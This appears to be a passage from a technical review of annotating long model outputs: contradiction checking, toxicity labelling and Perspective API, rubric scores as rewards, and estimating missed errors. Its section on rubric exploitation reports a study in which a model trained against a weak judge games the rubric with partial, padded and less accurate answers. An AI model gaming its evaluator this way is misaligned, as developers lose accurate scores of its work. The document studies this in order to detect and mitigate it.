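A checker can avoid comparing every pair by first extracting people, things, dates and states into a table. For answer B, the relevant rows would be:

| Subject | Date | State | Sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bridge | 1962 | Closed | 4 |
| Bridge | 1970 | Open to traffic | 27 |

The conflict is now easy to see, but only because the extractor filled in both rows correctly. If sentence 27 said that farmers drove their sheep across the bridge every market day in 1970, the extractor would have to infer that the bridge was open. The extractor can also drop conditions, as SAFE did when it extracted claims. A contradiction in a character's behaviour may not fit the table at all. In one of Sclar and colleagues' altered stories, Sir Launcelot is courteous and generous at the start, but his aloofness later causes rivalry.

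A second method compares only claims about the same subject. If 200 claims cover 20 subjects evenly, this leaves 900 pairs instead of 19,900. The reduction is smaller when many claims share a subject. In a history of a bridge, 100 claims about the bridge would produce 4,950 pairs on their own. The method also misses conflicts between claims filed under different subjects. For example, one sentence might say that the bridge was the only way across the river, and another that a ferry was still running a mile downstream.

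*LegalWiz* filters in stages. A fast search selects candidate pairs, an entailment model labels them, and a larger language model checks those labelled contradictory or with low confidence. This saves money, but the larger model can't recover a pair that an earlier stage wrongly discarded. Li and colleagues' checker searches the story separately for five broad categories of error, extracts suspicious passages and compares them. It found 57% to 63% of planted errors in four categories but only 35% of those in the fifth, narration and style. The published results don't show whether it missed the rest during extraction or comparison.

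A third method keeps a running summary and checks each new sentence against it, which takes only 29 checks for a 30-sentence answer. If the summary omits the closure in 1962, the checker cannot detect that sentence 27 conflicts with it. An omission can also cause a false alarm. Sclar and colleagues describe a tale in which a dragon falls asleep for a year, his brothers wake him, and he chases a prince. A model's summary left out the waking, so the dragon seemed to chase the prince while still asleep. The method also reads in only one direction, so the checker would flag sentence 27 even if sentence 28 explained that the bridge had reopened.

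As another shortcut, Li and colleagues suggest checking the passages where the model was least certain of its next word. In two Qwen models, average uncertainty was 12% and 19% higher in contradictory passages than in the stories as a whole. This check would miss contradictions in passages where the model was confident, and these averages don't show how many it would catch.

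## How is toxicity labelled in a long text?

The insult in answer B is in a single sentence, whereas a contradiction involves two passages. An annotator can highlight the insult without looking anything up, but toxicity is still hard to label because readers disagree about what is offensive and the surrounding text can change a sentence's meaning.

### Marking the toxic words

Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2021) ran a competition, *SemEval-2021 Task 5*, to find the words that make a text toxic. For each of about 10,600 online comments that most earlier annotators had called toxic, they had up to seven crowdworkers highlight the words responsible. A character counted as toxic if a majority had highlighted it. The comments averaged only about 200 characters.

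Agreement was moderate. Character-level kappa averaged 0.61 on a sample of 35 comments and stayed above 0.55 on samples of up to 1,000. CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators almost never agreed on exact spans, but the crowdworkers here had an easier job. They knew that each comment was supposed to be toxic, and most of the toxic spans were single words such as "stupid" or "idiot".

The table shows how well programs found the same characters, measured by F1 on a scale from 0 to 100.

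| System | F1 |
| --- | --- |
| Best team | 70.8 |
| Median team | 67.6 |
| List of words often marked in the training comments | 65.0 |
| Random marking | 12.2 |

The word list came within 6 points of the winner, so the competition mostly tested whether a program could recognise offensive words. But an expression can be toxic even if none of its words is toxic individually, as Palliser Sans and Rial Farràs (2021) point out in *HLE-UPC at SemEval-2021 Task 5*.

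The span format handles such comments badly. The instructions told annotators to highlight nothing both when a comment wasn't toxic and when the whole comment was toxic. A comment could also end up without a span because annotators highlighted different words and none got a majority. *WLV-RIT at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021), by one of the teams, reports 485 comments without spans among the 7,939 used for training. One of them calls a man and his mother "silver spoon parasites". A detector trained only on the spans would learn that this comment contains nothing to flag, so a developer also needs a yes/no label for the sentence or comment.

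### When the surrounding text matters

Three passages that could appear in a text about the bridge show what each kind of label misses.

| Passage | Offensive words | Each sentence alone | Whole text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The history quotes an 1878 newspaper that called the bridge's labourers vermin | Yes | Probably toxic | Acceptable if the history reports the abuse without endorsing it |
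| In a story, the toll-keeper calls a traveller vermin | Yes | Probably toxic | Depends on the policy for fiction |
| One sentence says the labourers' families settled by the river, and the next says that thefts there should surprise nobody | No | Harmless | Demeaning |

For the first two passages, an annotator could record who is speaking, who the target is and whether the text endorses the words. A long quotation makes this harder because the insult may come well after the sentence that introduces the speaker. For the third passage, the annotator needs to link two sentences, as they would when labelling a contradiction.

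Automatic classifiers often fail on such cases. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, the classifier used in Wu and colleagues' toxicity experiment. Perspective scored text without information about who wrote it or whom it was about. It labelled replies objecting to abuse as hateful, and it missed hatred that readers can recognise only with background knowledge. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that a successor accept the speaker, the target and the preceding text as input, and report when any of these is missing.

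### From sentence scores to one verdict

Suppose a classifier gives each sentence a score from 0 to 1. One 200-sentence history contains a vicious insult, which scores 1, and 199 harmless sentences, which score 0. Another is faintly contemptuous throughout, and each of its 200 sentences scores 0.1.

| Rule | One insult | Contempt throughout | Worse text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 0.005 | 0.1 | Contempt throughout |
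| Maximum | 1 | 0.1 | One insult |
| Mean of the ten highest scores | 0.1 | 0.1 | Neither |

The verdict changes with the rule, even though the classifier's scores are the same in every row. An annotator asked for a single score for the whole text also applies a rule of their own, but nobody knows which one.

The maximum suits a policy that forbids any insult, but it makes false alarms much more common in long texts. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless sentences, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one flag in a clean text of n sentences is

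1 − 0.995ⁿ

Suppose a text is labelled toxic when a classifier flags any of its sentences, and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless sentence in 200. If these errors are independent, a harmless text has a 14% chance of being labelled toxic at 30 sentences and a 63% chance at 200. To keep the chance at 5% for 200 sentences, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one sentence in 3,900. Requiring two flags would lower the 63% to 26%, but a text with one insult would then be labelled toxic only if the classifier also wrongly flagged a harmless sentence.

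Errors are unlikely to be independent across sentences. A classifier that flags sentences for naming a minority will flag many sentences in a history of that minority and few elsewhere. It would flag fewer clean texts overall than a classifier with the same average error rate and independent errors, but it would flag nearly all the clean texts about that group.

Real error rates can be far higher than 0.5%. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) tested three small language models on Wikipedia comments, judged one at a time. Its figures imply that Qwen2.5, the most accurate, wrongly flagged about 13% of the non-toxic comments, and Llama 3 about 30%. These rates would presumably be lower for a calm history of a bridge than for comments from people arguing.

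The researchers also gave the models up to 200 numbered sentences at once and asked which were harmful. The models estimated the share of harmful sentences fairly well but often picked the wrong ones. They missed more harmful sentences as the researchers added harmless ones, and they found explicit abuse more reliably than implicit abuse. Harmful sentences near the beginning were generally the easiest to find. In the main test of adding harmless sentences, even the sparsest text had 10 harmful sentences in 200, so a single insult could be harder to find. The sentences were also unrelated posts in random order, so the test doesn't measure how well models follow a demeaning argument through connected prose.

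### Who finds a sentence toxic?

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 short posts and answer questions about their beliefs. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people without swearing, five were in African American English, and five contained swearwords that didn't refer to anyone's identity.

People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the prejudiced posts as less racist. The correlation was −0.57, so the scale accounts for about a third of the variation in ratings (0.57² ≈ 0.32). Race mattered less, with Black participants rating the posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average and white participants 3.59. People with more racist beliefs were also slightly more likely to rate the posts in African American English as racist (a correlation of 0.09). People with more traditional values rated swearing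 as more offensive (0.25).

Fifteen hand-picked posts are a small sample, but a second study with 571 posts and six annotators per post also linked annotators' racist beliefs to lower toxicity ratings for anti-Black posts. Sap and colleagues deliberately asked for opinions and did not define toxicity, so the results don't show how much a detailed guideline would reduce the variation in ratings.

Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* and found that those who had been harassed were more likely to call a random online comment toxic.

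Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected far more opinions on each item. In one part of the dataset, 123 Americans rated the chatbot's last reply in each of 350 conversations where people had tried to provoke it. The conversations were at most five turns long. The researchers discarded 19 raters for poor work, leaving 104 ratings per conversation. Each rater answered 16 questions about safety, and the maximum rule applied to these questions instead of to sentences, so a single "Yes" meant that the rater had judged the conversation unsafe.

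The majority of raters disagreed with an in-house safety expert on 34% of the conversations. The expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe" on 30%, and the reverse happened on 4%. Some of this disagreement is about things other than toxicity, because the questions also covered misinformation, politics and product endorsements.

### Keeping the disagreement or settling it

Suppose 40% of readers would call sentence 15 of answer B toxic. If a developer asks three random readers and takes the majority view, the label will be "toxic" 35% of the time and "not toxic" otherwise. Either way, the label doesn't show that readers disagree. Sap and colleagues therefore suggest training classifiers to predict how labels are distributed among annotators. Hartmann and colleagues want a score to reflect how far people agree, and want developers to document systematic disagreement between groups instead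 of averaging it away. A developer who knows that 40% of readers object can set a strict limit for a children's app and a looser one for crime fiction.

But a model has to either write the sentence or not, and annotators can use a written policy to decide which it should do. A second annotator can also check a policy label against the guideline, which isn't possible with an opinion. The distribution of opinions also depends on whom the developer recruits. If many people on a panel hold racist beliefs, the panel will rate an anti-Black post as less toxic, and the developer may not want to count those votes. Some disagreement comes from carelessness, and Aroyo and colleagues say researchers still need better ways to separate it from sincere differences.

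An opinion label records how a reader reacts to a text and a policy label records whether the text breaks a rule, so neither can replace the other. Policy labels are cheaper for long answers. The median time to rate a DICES conversation was two minutes, so 104 ratings of one short conversation take about three and a half hours. A developer could have trained annotators apply a policy to every sentence, and pay for a large panel's opinions only where those annotators disagree.

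### The rise and closure of Perspective

Many published toxicity results depend on Perspective, which Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017, mainly to help websites moderate comments. It was free and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Jigsaw trained it on comments that people had labelled. Under its public definition, a toxic comment had to be both rude and likely to make people leave the discussion, but under the annotators' instructions, either was enough.

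Language model developers then adopted it. In Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), a Jigsaw manager said that companies including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used it to evaluate their models' output and filter training data. In Hartmann and colleagues' review, 61 papers used it to evaluate language models and 29 to filter training data. Using one classifier for both jobs can hide its mistakes. If it wrongly removes a dialect from the training data, it won't penalise the resulting model for handling that dialect badly.

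Perspective was particularly unsuited to long answers. Talas and Hutchings, in *Hacker's Paradise*, tested it on song lyrics and found that it accepted up to 20 kilobytes of text but scored only the first 501 characters. If the sentences in answer B average 100 characters, Perspective would have scored about the first five and missed the insult in sentence 15. A developer could submit each sentence separately, but would then lose the context and have to choose a rule for combining the scores.

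The scores are also easy to misread. Jigsaw normalised them on a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. Even if a score of 0.7 meant a 70% chance of toxicity in that dataset, it would mean only about a 2% chance for a sentence from a text where one sentence in 100 is toxic.

Other errors affected short texts as well. Jigsaw's early tests showed that Perspective rated "I am a gay man" as toxic, and later studies found that it flagged African American English too often. Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. Jigsaw also retrained the model without assigning version numbers. When researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon and colleagues, 2023) reports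 that rescoring also changed the toxicity ranking of the models in HELM, a widely used benchmark.

Perspective may have been no worse than its competitors. Hartmann and colleagues note that its faults were easier to find because Jigsaw published unusually detailed documentation, and that it did better than academic hate speech classifiers in realistic tests.

Jigsaw will run Perspective API until December 31, 2026, and won't provide direct help with moving to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that date, nobody will be able to rerun an evaluation that used the API. Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, which preserve a baseline but can't be used to evaluate new text. For new work, the researchers recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers whose weights are public.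 Detoxify, the most used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data, so it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma take a written policy as part of their input, so their results depend on the policy's wording.

### Recent tests of long outputs

Little research from 2025 or 2026 tests toxicity in model outputs longer than a paragraph. In *CausalDetox* (2026), people rated the toxicity and fluency of continuations of a single toxic sentence. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) measured the average Perspective score of models' responses to prompts designed to bypass their safety training. Most models had low averages, although some responses were highly toxic. If the 501-character limit still applied, any toxic passage beyond it had no effect on the response's score.

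Two benchmarks from 2025, LongSafety and LongSafetyBench, deal with long inputs. Ghorbanpour and Fraser describe their main measure as whether a model's output complies with a safety policy, which doesn't show where in the output a violation occurs. Huang and colleagues tested reward models by inserting harmful passages into answers of up to 8,000 tokens. None of these studies measures how often models insult someone deep in their own long answers, or how reliably annotators would notice.

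## Do separate scores on written criteria improve on an overall choice?

An annotator can also record what is good or bad about an answer without marking any of its text. A rubric is a list of criteria for the whole answer, and a person or a language model scores the answer on each criterion separately. If an answer either meets a criterion or doesn't, the usual overall score is

score = total weight of the criteria the answer meets / total weight of all the criteria

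A fixed rubric has the same criteria for every prompt, such as "contains no false statements". A prompt-specific rubric lists what a good answer to one prompt should contain or avoid. The table shows a prompt-specific rubric for the history of the bridge, assuming that only answer B mentions the flood that destroyed the earlier bridge.

| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B | Historian's weight | School publisher's weight |
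| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives 1878 as the opening year | No | Yes | 4 | 2 |
| Mentions the flood | No | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| Doesn't contradict itself | Yes | No | 3 | 3 |
| Doesn't insult anyone | Yes | No | 1 | 4 |

B wins by 0.6 to 0.4 with the historian's weights, but A wins by 0.7 to 0.3 with the publisher's, even though the yes-or-no answers are the same. A developer using a rubric therefore still has to decide how much each fault matters. If they keep the separate scores, they can change the weights later without paying for new annotations.

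### Which criteria predict people's choices?

A developer could choose the weights that best reproduce people's choices. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million comparisons between answers to about 300,000 questions that call for a detailed explanation. Most come from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, where an answer counts as preferred if it got a higher score than one posted earlier.

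The researchers scored answers on nine criteria with automatic tools and fitted a logistic regression to a sample of 5,074 comparisons:

P(first answer preferred) = sigmoid(sum of weight × difference in score)

This is the Bradley-Terry model with a weighted sum of the nine scores as the reward.

| Criterion | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| Coherence | 0.59 |
| Completeness | 0.41 |
| Conciseness | 0.17 |
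| Use of examples | 0.12 |
| Fluency | 0.09 |
| Factuality | 0.05 |
| Specificity | 0.04 |
| Grammar | −0.04 |
| Relevance | −0.31 |

If these weights apply to the 1-to-5 scale the researchers describe, one extra point for coherence raises an answer's predicted chance of winning from 50% to 64%. Going from the lowest factuality score to the highest raises it only from 50% to 55%.

The regression matched 68.3% of people's choices in the test set. Three language models that picked the better answer matched 68.3% to 69.4%, and GPT-4o reached 69.8% when its prompt included definitions of the nine criteria. The paper gives conflicting sizes for the test set, but even with the largest, 1,416 pairs, each figure has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the methods did about equally well. Language models also produced the regression's scores for coherence and completeness, the two criteria with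 the largest weights. The regression's advantage is that a developer can see how much each criterion contributed.

But predicting people's choices doesn't show that a criterion is right. Factuality may have a low weight because people voting on Reddit often can't tell whether an answer is true. The factuality scores are also noisy because they come from VeriScore, which counts many true statements as unsupported, and noise lowers a weight even when people care about accuracy. The negative weight for relevance is equally hard to interpret. Jahan and colleagues suggest that wordy answers score well on relevance but lose comparisons. The relevance and coherence scores may also overlap, in which case a regression can give one a negative weight to offset the other. A developer who used these weights as a reward would penalize relevance and give almost no credit for accuracy.

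### Rubrics written for one question

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used people's choices to train a model that writes a new rubric for each question. They collected 5,651 pairs of research reports, and three experts from a pool of 16, all with at least a master's degree, judged each pair. Two experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs on average (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.43), and all three agreed on 57.8%. Kappa ranged from 0.35 for the arts to 0.50 for law.

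During training, the model wrote several rubrics for a question, and a judge model used each one to score both reports. A rubric earned +1 if the experts' preferred report scored higher and −1 if it didn't. The reward also included another language model's rating of the rubric and a penalty for invalid formatting. The table shows how often each method picked the report that most of the experts preferred.

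| Method | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed rubric written by people | 48.8% |
| GPT-5 picks a report directly | 59.9% |
| GPT-5 writes a rubric for each question | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B writes a rubric, without training | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B writes a rubric, after training | 65.7% |

GPT-5 did about as well with its own rubrics as without them, so writing out criteria may not help much by itself. Training on the experts' choices helped more, but with about 565 test pairs, each figure has a standard error of about 2 points.

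Lv and colleagues treat the 71.4% agreement between experts as a practical upper limit on accuracy, which would leave the trained model little room to improve. But the labels are majority votes, which are more reliable than single opinions. If each expert picked the better report 83% of the time on every pair, two experts would agree on about 71% of pairs, but the majority of three would be right about 92% of the time, so a perfect judge would match 92% of the labels. The limit would be as low as 71.4% only if some pairs had an obvious winner and the experts were in effect choosing at random on all the rest. The true limit is somewhere between 71.4% and 92%.

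The researchers also used the rubrics as rewards to train an agent that writes research reports. They scored the agent on DeepResearch Bench, where language models grade the reports. It scored 41.8 before training, 42.9 after training with a fixed rubric, 43.4 with GPT-5's rubrics and 49.3 with rubrics from the model trained to write them. These scores combine comprehensiveness, depth, instruction following and readability, so they don't show whether the reports became more accurate. The rubric-writing model also couldn't learn much about accuracy from the experts' choices, because the researchers had removed reports with evident factual errors before the experts saw them.

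### Ratings and choices on the same answers

Comparisons between ratings and choices are usually unfair because the two come from different data. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) collected both for the same answers. Annotators first rated each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose the better of two answers, marked it as slightly better, better or much better, and explained their choice.

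The researchers trained reward models on each kind of label, all starting from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. One version used the strength of the preference, m, which is 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better", to multiply the usual loss:

−m × log sigmoid(reward of chosen answer − reward of rejected answer)

A "much better" pair therefore counts as much as three "slightly better" pairs. The table shows the reward models' accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether they give the better of two answers the higher score.

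| Training labels | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Choices only | 91.5% |
| Choices multiplied by strength | 92.7% |
| Ratings on all five criteria | 92.4% |
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0% |
| Helpfulness ratings, then choices multiplied by strength | 93.7% |
| Written reasons for the choices | 88.1% |

A further adjustment to the combined model's parameters raised its accuracy to 94.1%. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs, so differences of less than a point could easily be chance. The best model trained on ratings and the best trained on choices did about equally well, and adding the four other criteria didn't improve on using helpfulness alone. Combining ratings and choices may have helped because each contains information the other lacks. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time.

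This is the fairest test of ratings against choices, but the annotators had already rated both answers when they chose between them, which may have made their choices more careful than usual. RewardBench also measures only overall choices, so it can't show whether the separate ratings would help a developer find out what is wrong with a model.

The study measured agreement with weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Kappa was 0.49 for the raw preferences. It rose to 0.88 after the researchers kept only the three most similar labels for each pair and removed pairs where the annotators still disagreed widely or had no clear preference on average. The higher figure mostly reflects this filtering.

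### Criteria written by doctors

The criteria in HelpSteer2 are general, but experts can also write criteria for individual prompts. OpenAI did this for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, and GPT-4.1 checks each answer against them. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reported that by April 2025 answers from GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher than answers physicians wrote themselves. GPT-4.1 therefore graded both its own answers and the physicians'.

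For part of the benchmark, physicians also judged whether answers met the criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments, covering 34 criteria. Most answers had two judges, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of judgments were "met", this corresponds to a kappa of about 0.38. That is slightly lower than for the overall choices in the summarization and InstructGPT studies, so narrow criteria don't guarantee better agreement, though the comparison is rough because the tasks are so different.

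Rewording the criteria might not help much either, because the criterion being judged explained only 4% to 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Differences between individual physicians, such as how strict they were, explained only 2.4% of the variation in the judgments. Physicians disagreed more when the conversation was ambiguous or left out information they needed, but not when the medical evidence was uncertain. Clearer prompts might therefore help a little, although missing information and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation.

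GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) later tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the same judgments. The model did better than the average physician on three of the seven themes, but trailed the average physician most on complex responses.

### Training on rubric scores

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions. A language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question, usually based on a reference answer. For a question about treating a patient whose blood was dangerously acidic, the criteria included the right formula, a safe dose for the first four hours and the reason for not correcting the acidity all at once.

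The researchers tried two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In the first, GPT-4o-mini judged the answer on each criterion separately, and a formula combined the results. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding common mistakes 0.9. In the second, GPT-4o-mini read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to each question and makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely.

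The single rating worked better overall. The table compares it with ratings given without a rubric, for models trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| What the judge saw besides the question and answer | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
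| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

These results are stronger evidence for using written criteria than for scoring them separately. The rubric may have helped mainly by specifying what the judge should check. In another experiment, removing the labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, so the choice of weights may not have mattered much here. A fixed list of general criteria did worse than criteria written for each question.

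The test also favored training with rubrics, because HealthBench grades answers with rubrics. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so the model could have learned what this judge accepts. Gunjal and colleagues also used GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test that doesn't depend on a rubric, to test models trained on science questions. The model trained with rubrics scored up to 7% higher in relative terms than the one trained on ratings without a rubric or reference answer.

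### How models exploit rubrics

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied what a model learns from a weak judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 training steps, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the same answers using the same rubrics.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward kept rising, but the stronger judges' scores levelled off. By the end of training on medical questions, all three stronger judges rejected 65% of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly accepted since the previous check, up from 39% at the start. With GPT-OSS-120B, this share stayed between 15% and 21%. The mistakes were of three kinds, and each made up about a third of the total:

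- The answer met only part of a criterion. For example, it said when the bridge closed when the criterion required the date and the reason.
- The judge assumed something that the answer didn't say.
- The answer covered the right topic but not the specific point.

A better judge solved only part of the problem. In medicine, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 preferred the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without them. On a 7-point scale, the trained model's answers were 1.07 points better on completeness but 0.85 worse on factual correctness, 1.10 worse on relevance and 2.91 worse on conciseness.

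The rubrics' weighting probably explains part of this. About 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and only 9% was for being correct or avoiding something. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, nine that each require a piece of content and one that requires the answer to contain no false statements. An accurate answer with five of the nine pieces scores 0.6. If the model adds three more pieces and a dozen false statements, the score rises to 0.8, because any number of false statements fails only one criterion.

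The evidence is limited because language models made all these judgments and the researchers ran each training setup only once. They also didn't test whether changing the balance of the rubrics would fix the problem. The judges working without rubrics still rated five general qualities, so the result is partly a disagreement between prompt-specific and fixed criteria. It suggests that a developer needs both, even though fixed criteria did badly on their own in the studies by Gunjal and colleagues and by Lv and colleagues.

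### Faults that nobody foresaw

Rubric writers can list the facts a history should contain much more easily than all the errors it could contain. Someone writing a rubric for the bridge is unlikely to think of adding "doesn't invent a railway line across it". The criterion "contains no false statements" would cover that error, but the judge would then have to check every claim in the answer, and a short list was supposed to avoid that difficult work.

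Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria for specific mistakes, or updating the rubric as the model changes during training. Writing good criteria for mistakes may be hard. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the criteria about common mistakes, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suspect that language models are bad at predicting which mistakes matter.

Other researchers have proposed changes to the rubric or the training:

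- *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in a rubric and repairs them before training starts.
- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the model can't adapt to one fixed list. This can't penalize a fault that none of the criteria mention.
- HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark, adjusts its scores for the length of the answer, according to *InclusionMed* (2026). This discourages padding but not false statements.

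Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probability of it writing those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities moved closer together as the model learned to do what the rubric required. In training with the weak judge, they stopped converging at about the time the stronger judges' scores peaked. A developer can use this to detect when the model has begun to exploit the judge's mistakes, but probably not to detect that the rubric lacks a criterion, because the measure depends on the same rubric.

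Another objection is that the criteria and their weights are arbitrary. *GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench because HealthBench's physicians wrote and weighted criteria without a transparent reason for ranking one above another. GAPS derives its own criteria from clinical guidelines, but this works only for topics that have such guidelines, which excludes a topic like the history of a bridge.

Rubric scores also don't show where a fault is. If answer B fails the criterion "doesn't contradict itself", the developer still has to find that sentences 4 and 27 conflict. A judge could quote the passages behind each decision, and Mahmoud and colleagues' judges had to explain every yes or no, but the reward used only the yes or no. For omissions, a rubric can be more useful than marking the text, because a failed criterion shows what is missing.

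## How much do human graders miss?

Two annotators may mark answer B differently because one of them missed an error, because they disagree about whether a passage is an error, or because they highlight different words for the same objection. A kappa for exact spans counts all three as disagreement, although they need different remedies.

| Why the marks differ | Clearer guidelines | Reviewing the disputed marks together | More annotators |
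| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One annotator overlooked the contradiction between sentences 4 and 27 | Help a little, for example by telling annotators to compare dates | Usually settles it, because both can reread the two sentences | Make it likelier that somebody notices |
| They disagree about whether sentence 15 is an insult | Settle it if they define an insult | Produces one label, but one annotator has to give way | Show how common each view is |
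| One marked two words of sentence 15 and the other marked all of it | Settle it with a rule about what to mark | Rarely worth the time | Add more versions of the same mark |

### Telling a miss from a disagreement

When two annotators highlight the same problem with different boundaries, a program can usually recognise the match by checking whether the highlights overlap. In *MisSpans* (2026), a dataset of false passages in fake news, agreement was much higher when any overlap counted than when the spans had to match exactly. But checking for overlap doesn't resolve every disagreement. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that in nearly perfect translations several paragraphs long, annotators often disagree about whether a subtle imperfection is an error at all.

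A developer can separate misses from disagreements by showing each annotator the passages that only the other one marked as errors. An annotator who accepts a mark probably overlooked the error, and one who rejects it disagrees. *VariErr NLI* (2024) used a similar test on labels for whether one short text supports or contradicts another. Annotators explained each label, then judged the explanations in a second round, including their own. A label counted as a mistake only if none of the annotators who had given it still stood by their explanation.

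Graders may also mark errors where there are none. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) had 124 crowdworkers mark errors in short texts by comparing them with longer descriptions. Only 24% passed the attention checks. In-house experts reviewed a sample of the marks and found no error in slightly over half. The researchers suspect that annotators marked information as false when they couldn't quickly find it in the source.

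Guidelines can remove most disagreement if the task has objective criteria. In *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024), one annotator labelled each response and another verified the label. The researchers discarded only 3.8% of cases for being subjective or containing other kinds of error. Three annotators then averaged an F1 of 95.7 out of 100 on a sample, but they only had to decide whether a response contained an error. They did not have to locate it.

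More annotators don't help when the guideline is the problem. In *What Counts as a Mistake?* (2026), AI annotators labelled mistakes in transcripts of people reciting the Quran from memory. In the cases where all six runs differed from the reference labels, the cause was one rule in the rubric and one convention about spans. A later run with the model Fable 5.1 mostly followed the span convention but still broke the rubric rule, which readers could not have worked out for themselves.

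### Estimating the errors that nobody marked

Two annotators can also miss the same error, which no comparison of their marks will reveal. But the overlap between their marks gives a rough idea of how often this happens. In the earlier example, each annotator marked 10 of 100 sentences as wrong, and 5 of those sentences were the same. Suppose all the marks are correct and the annotators worked separately. The first annotator found 5 of the 10 errors that the second one found, which suggests that the first finds about half of all errors. The first annotator's 10 marks would then be half of the total:

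estimated total = 10 × 10 / 5 = 20

Together the annotators found 15 errors, so about 5 remain. This method is called capture-recapture, because ecologists use it to estimate an animal population from the number of marked animals in a second catch.

With so few marks, the estimate is very uncertain. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, derive an average for the number of missed items that takes account of all the possible totals, including very large ones. Here it gives

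(10 − 5 + 1) × (10 − 5 + 1) / 5 = 7.2

with a standard deviation of 6.6. The annotators could have missed almost nothing or nearly as many errors as they found. If a developer pooled marks from ten such texts, and each annotator had 100 marks with 50 in common, the estimate would be 52 missed errors with a standard deviation of 15.

The estimate is also too low if some errors are easier to see than others. Suppose the text contains 4 obvious errors, which every annotator finds, and 36 subtle ones, each of which an annotator has a one in six chance of finding.

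| Errors | Total | Each annotator finds | Both find | Neither finds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obvious | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Subtle | 36 | 6 | 1 | 25 |
| All | 40 | 10 | 5 | 25 |

Each annotator still marks 10 errors, and 5 of these are still marked by both, so the simple estimate is still 20. But there are 40 errors, so the annotators have missed 25 instead of 5. Most of the errors they both marked are obvious ones, which makes both annotators look more thorough than they are. Finding 90% of the errors would take about 12 annotators, compared with 4 if all 20 errors in the first calculation were equally easy to find. Annotators may have almost no chance of noticing a plausible false date unless they look it up, and the estimate leaves out errors like this.

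Other problems make the estimate too high. If 2 of each annotator's unshared marks are false alarms, the calculation becomes 8 × 8 / 5 = 12.8, and the annotators have missed about 2 errors instead of 5. The estimate also rises if one annotator concentrates on the beginning of the text and the other on the end, because fewer of their marks overlap.

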